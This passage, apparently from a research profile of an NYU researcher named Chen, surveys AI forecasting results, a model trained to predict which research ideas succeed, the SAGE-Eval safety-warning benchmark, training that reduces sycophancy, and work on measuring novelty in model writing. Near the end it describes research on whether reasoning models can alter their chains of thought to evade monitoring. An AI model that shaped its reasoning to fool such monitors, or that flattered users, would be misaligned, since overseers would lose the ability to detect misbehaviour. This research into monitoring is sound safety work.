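Metaculus runs a separate test that avoids the main weakness of ForecastBench by having people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that a team of ten professional forecasters scored 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots, a difference that was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

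These points are on a different scale from Brier scores, so the size of the gap cannot be compared with ForecastBench's, but the trend is the same. Humans had a large lead in mid-2025 that had almost disappeared a year later. This result applies only to the best bots, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

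Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and AI. They held five of the top ten places on 20 August 2026, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company. In September, AI systems took the top two places, the first time an AI had won, AFP reported in October 2026 (*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*).

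Models may still struggle with pairs of events, as they did early on. Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in November that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. But about a year earlier, the institute had found that models did much worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Experts there told Alexander they thought AI still trailed top superforecasters on these questions, and the institute is preparing a new test of this.

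### Chen's role since the paper

No public source cited here shows Chen working on ForecastBench after the paper. The 2025 conference paper is the only ForecastBench publication under Chen's name in ML Anthology. Bastani, Kučinskas, Karger and Reynolds wrote the signed updates on the new scoring and later results, and the July 2026 announcement names no individual authors. A public record of Karger and colleagues' code repository does not list Chen among the people who reported problems or proposed changes, but it also does not show who wrote the code, so Chen may still have contributed.

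## What has Chen worked on at NYU besides ForecastBench?

Most of Chen's other research at NYU tests what language models can do and how safely they behave. One study, closely related to forecasting, trained a model to predict which of two AI research ideas would work better. Another, SAGE-Eval, measured how reliably models warn people about well-known dangers. The best model tested in 2025 passed the tests for only 58% of the safety facts. Chen has also studied the originality of models' writing and ways to monitor models for misbehaviour.

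### Predicting which research idea will work

Trying out an AI research idea can take weeks, and many promising ideas fail. Wen and colleagues tested whether a language model could pick the better of two ideas before either was tried. The model receives a research goal and descriptions of two methods, then predicts which will do better on a set of benchmarks (standard tests). A method that wins on four of five benchmarks, for example, is the correct answer.

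The team took its pairs from papers at major AI conferences. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to extract the methods and results, and to describe each method without revealing how well it performed. Papers often describe rival methods briefly and sometimes unfairly, so the team based its descriptions of those methods on their original papers. They compared methods only within a single paper, because different papers may test under different conditions. They also dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

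This produced 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the original papers. The most common mistake was treating a higher number as better on a measure where lower is better. Students earned $5 per check but lost $3 to anyone else who found an error in it. Over four rounds of cross-checking, the share of labels they found to be wrong fell from 11% to 2.5%.

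The prediction system's two main parts are a search tool and a fine-tuned model, as in the Berkeley forecasting system. At least one idea in each test pair is new, so no earlier paper contains the answer. The system instead looks for evidence about similar methods or parts of the new one, which requires the full papers. On 600 test pairs, GPT-4.1 was right 42.0% of the time without any papers, 38.8% with their abstracts and 53.0% with summaries of the full text.

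Fine-tuning helped much more, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy on the full test set from 51.4% to 77.0%. Unlike the Berkeley team, Wen and colleagues trained the model directly on outcomes. The risk of unreliable probabilities matters less here, because the model only has to choose between two ideas. Wen's team also trained a version of GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, but it scored only 48.0%. They suspect the untrained model's reasoning was too poor to learn from.

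Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, but their scoring makes that hard to judge. They asked every question twice, with the two ideas in opposite orders, and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the right idea both times. A model guessing at random each time would score 25%, not 50%. GPT-4.1's 51.4% may therefore reflect some skill, partly hidden by a tendency to favour an idea because of its position.

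### Did it beat human experts?

The team recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing and gave them 45 pairs on five topics, with five researchers to each topic. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each prediction. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). If only the most accurate researcher on each topic is counted, the experts were right on 27 (60.0%). This figure overstates the experts' skill, because the team chose the best ones by their answers to these same pairs.

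The system beat the majority vote by seven pairs, which is too few to settle whether it is better than experts. Wen and colleagues call the margin large, and it is large in percentage points. The result does show how hard the task is, since five specialists voting together did no better than chance.

### Leakage and shortcuts

To guard against leakage, the team used test pairs in which at least one idea came out after 1 June 2024, GPT-4.1's knowledge cut-off, and limited the search tool to papers from before that date. They also tested the system on unpublished ideas from an earlier study, in which researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. The system picked the winner in 21 of 33 comparisons (63.6%). This is the cleanest test of the system, but it is small, and random guessing would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time.

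A model could also do well without understanding the ideas, by choosing the newer one, because new methods usually beat older ones in the papers that introduce them. But Wen and colleagues found that the system was about as accurate when the older idea won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas also had little effect on its accuracy.

They then used a language model to suggest other possible shortcuts, such as preferring more specialised ideas, and tested 289 of them. The system averaged 81.3% accuracy when a shortcut pointed to the right answer and 68.5% when it pointed to the wrong one. A system that relied entirely on one shortcut would get almost everything wrong in the second case. The gap between the two scores suggests that these shortcuts influence the system somewhat, and the team acknowledges that it can't rule out other misleading cues.

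A follow-up by other researchers supports the main finding. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan trained much smaller models to predict the winner on one benchmark at a time. They argue that Wen and colleagues' majority vote across benchmarks can hide real differences between them. Their best small model scored 77.1% on their own test, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

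One of their models also scored 67.5% on 1,750 pairs supplied by Wen and colleagues. Mule and colleagues compare this with the 51.4% that GPT-4.1 scored without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned system's 77.0% is the fairer comparison, although it comes from a slightly different set of pairs. The small models' advantage shrank outside language processing. On newer benchmarks in areas such as speech and chemistry, the best of them scored 49.1% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%.

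### SAGE-Eval

Chen, Guy Davidson and Brenden Lake built SAGE-Eval to measure how reliably language models warn users about safety hazards without being asked. For example, someone might ask what else to serve a 10-month-old with melon balls, not knowing that melon balls are a choking hazard. A good answer includes a warning.

The test covers 104 safety facts from health, safety and regulatory sources, with about 100 prompts for each fact. The team built it with 144 human annotators. On the main score, a model passes a fact only if it responds safely to every prompt about it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, passing 58% of the facts (57% in Chen's first announcement in May 2025). OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini both passed fewer than 45%.

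A model can fail many facts under the strict score while giving most of the warnings. If it answers each prompt safely 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, its chance of passing all 100 prompts for a fact is 0.99^100, or about 37%. These figures therefore do not mean that Claude left out 42% of the warnings, although NYU's Center for Data Science described the result that way in the summary of an article Chen shared. The strict score is still useful, because a model that reliably applied a fact would do so however the question was worded.

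SAGE-Eval also has a less strict measure, the safety curve, which shows the share of facts on which a model passes at least a chosen percentage of prompts. At 100%, this share equals the strict score. Averaging the curve over a range of percentages gives a model some credit for facts on which it usually responds safely.

Chen, Davidson and Lake found only a weak link between a model's general capability and its score. They also used a power-law curve to forecast scores on larger sets of prompts. Adding prompts for the same facts cannot raise the strict score, because a model that fails one prompt fails the whole fact.

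All these results are for models that companies have since replaced. None of the sources cited here gives SAGE-Eval scores for the leading models of 2026, so the 58% figure is weak evidence of how those models would do.

### Teaching models to give the warning

Models often fail to apply safety facts they have learned. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this in three small models. Chen is the sixth of the paper's eight authors, all at NYU.

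In one example, a user asks for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. The method uses two copies of the same model. The teacher copy receives the question along with a reminder that children under 24 months should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes. The student copy receives only the question and writes an answer. The teacher then works out how likely it would have been to write each word of that answer, which gives a difference for every word:

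log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability)

Training updates only the student, and it reduces this difference on average. If the student has a 60% chance of opening with "Absolutely!" and the teacher has a 5% chance, the difference is log(0.60/0.05), or about 2.5, and training makes that opening less likely. The student gradually learns to answer as if it had seen the reminder.

The usual alternative is to have the teacher write example answers in advance and train the student to reproduce them. Han and colleagues compared the two methods on SAGE-Eval, using different subject areas for training and testing. Their method did better on two of the three models and about equally well on the third. However, it made one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, too cautious. On harmless questions, that model's average on the safety curve fell from 0.89 to 0.81.

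The same method reduced sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. The team gave models multiple-choice questions and added a false hint, such as "THE ANSWER IS C." Before training, the models chose the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time. The rate fell to 11.2% after training with the usual method and 8.1% with the new one.

### Measuring novelty

With Vishakh Padmakumar, He He and others, Chen studied whether language models write anything new. The paper first appeared as *Beyond Memorization* but has a new title at ICLR 2026. Padmakumar and colleagues measured originality as the share of short word sequences in a text that do not appear in the model's training data. They combined this with a quality score from GPT-4o, using the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either score is low. A text with 0.9 for originality and 0.1 for quality gets 0.18, rather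 than the 0.5 an ordinary average would give. They tested models whose training data is public, having them write stories, lines of poetry and creative uses for household objects. Larger models and those with extra training after the initial stage generally did better. Changing the prompt or making the model's word choices more random mostly increased originality but lowered quality.

The team also concludes that models' writing is less novel than people's, but the evidence for this is mixed. The comparison stories came from TinyStories, a collection written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so that part of the study compares models with other models. On poetry, lines from a model with extra training scored higher than the human-written ones. The project's data and code are on a GitHub account in Chen's name.

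### Monitoring and later work

The two monitoring papers listed by ML Anthology deal with harm that builds up over a series of requests. Rico Angell and He He at NYU co-authored both, along with Nitish Joshi and Yulin Chen. Angell also worked on the cherry tomato study.

Chen worked on another 2026 project through MATS, an AI safety research programme that lists Chen as a fellow. The resulting paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. Chen and McCarthy wrote it with colleagues including He He and four OpenAI researchers. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, and developers can check it for signs of misbehaviour. These checks would be less reliable if models could easily change what they write in their chains of thought.

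The team tested this by giving models instructions about their reasoning, such as to work through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the chain of thought. Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed this kind of task only 5% of the time. OpenAI reports in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* that none of the leading models tested scored above 15.4%. The company considers the low scores reassuring for now but does not know whether they will last, and it planned to report the measure for its future leading models. Its article names only the four OpenAI authors, not Chen.

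### What Chen has said publicly

Chen's public comments are mostly about research. Chen began the SAGE-Eval announcement on Bluesky by asking, "Do LLMs [large language models] show systematic generalization of safety facts to novel scenarios?" and then answered with the scores. Davidson shared the post and gave Chen most of the credit, joking that Davidson and Lake had been "trying not to cause too much trouble".

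On an online forum, Chen commented on someone else's experiments testing whether reasoning models still secretly think about forbidden words they avoid using. Chen pointed out that the words were central to the questions, so any correct reasoning would be close to them in meaning, and suggested forbidding words irrelevant to the questions as a comparison.

Chen's profile there reads "Safety Research at NYU". The public statements cited here include no interviews or talks, and none gives Chen's views on AI timelines or how dangerous advanced AI could be.
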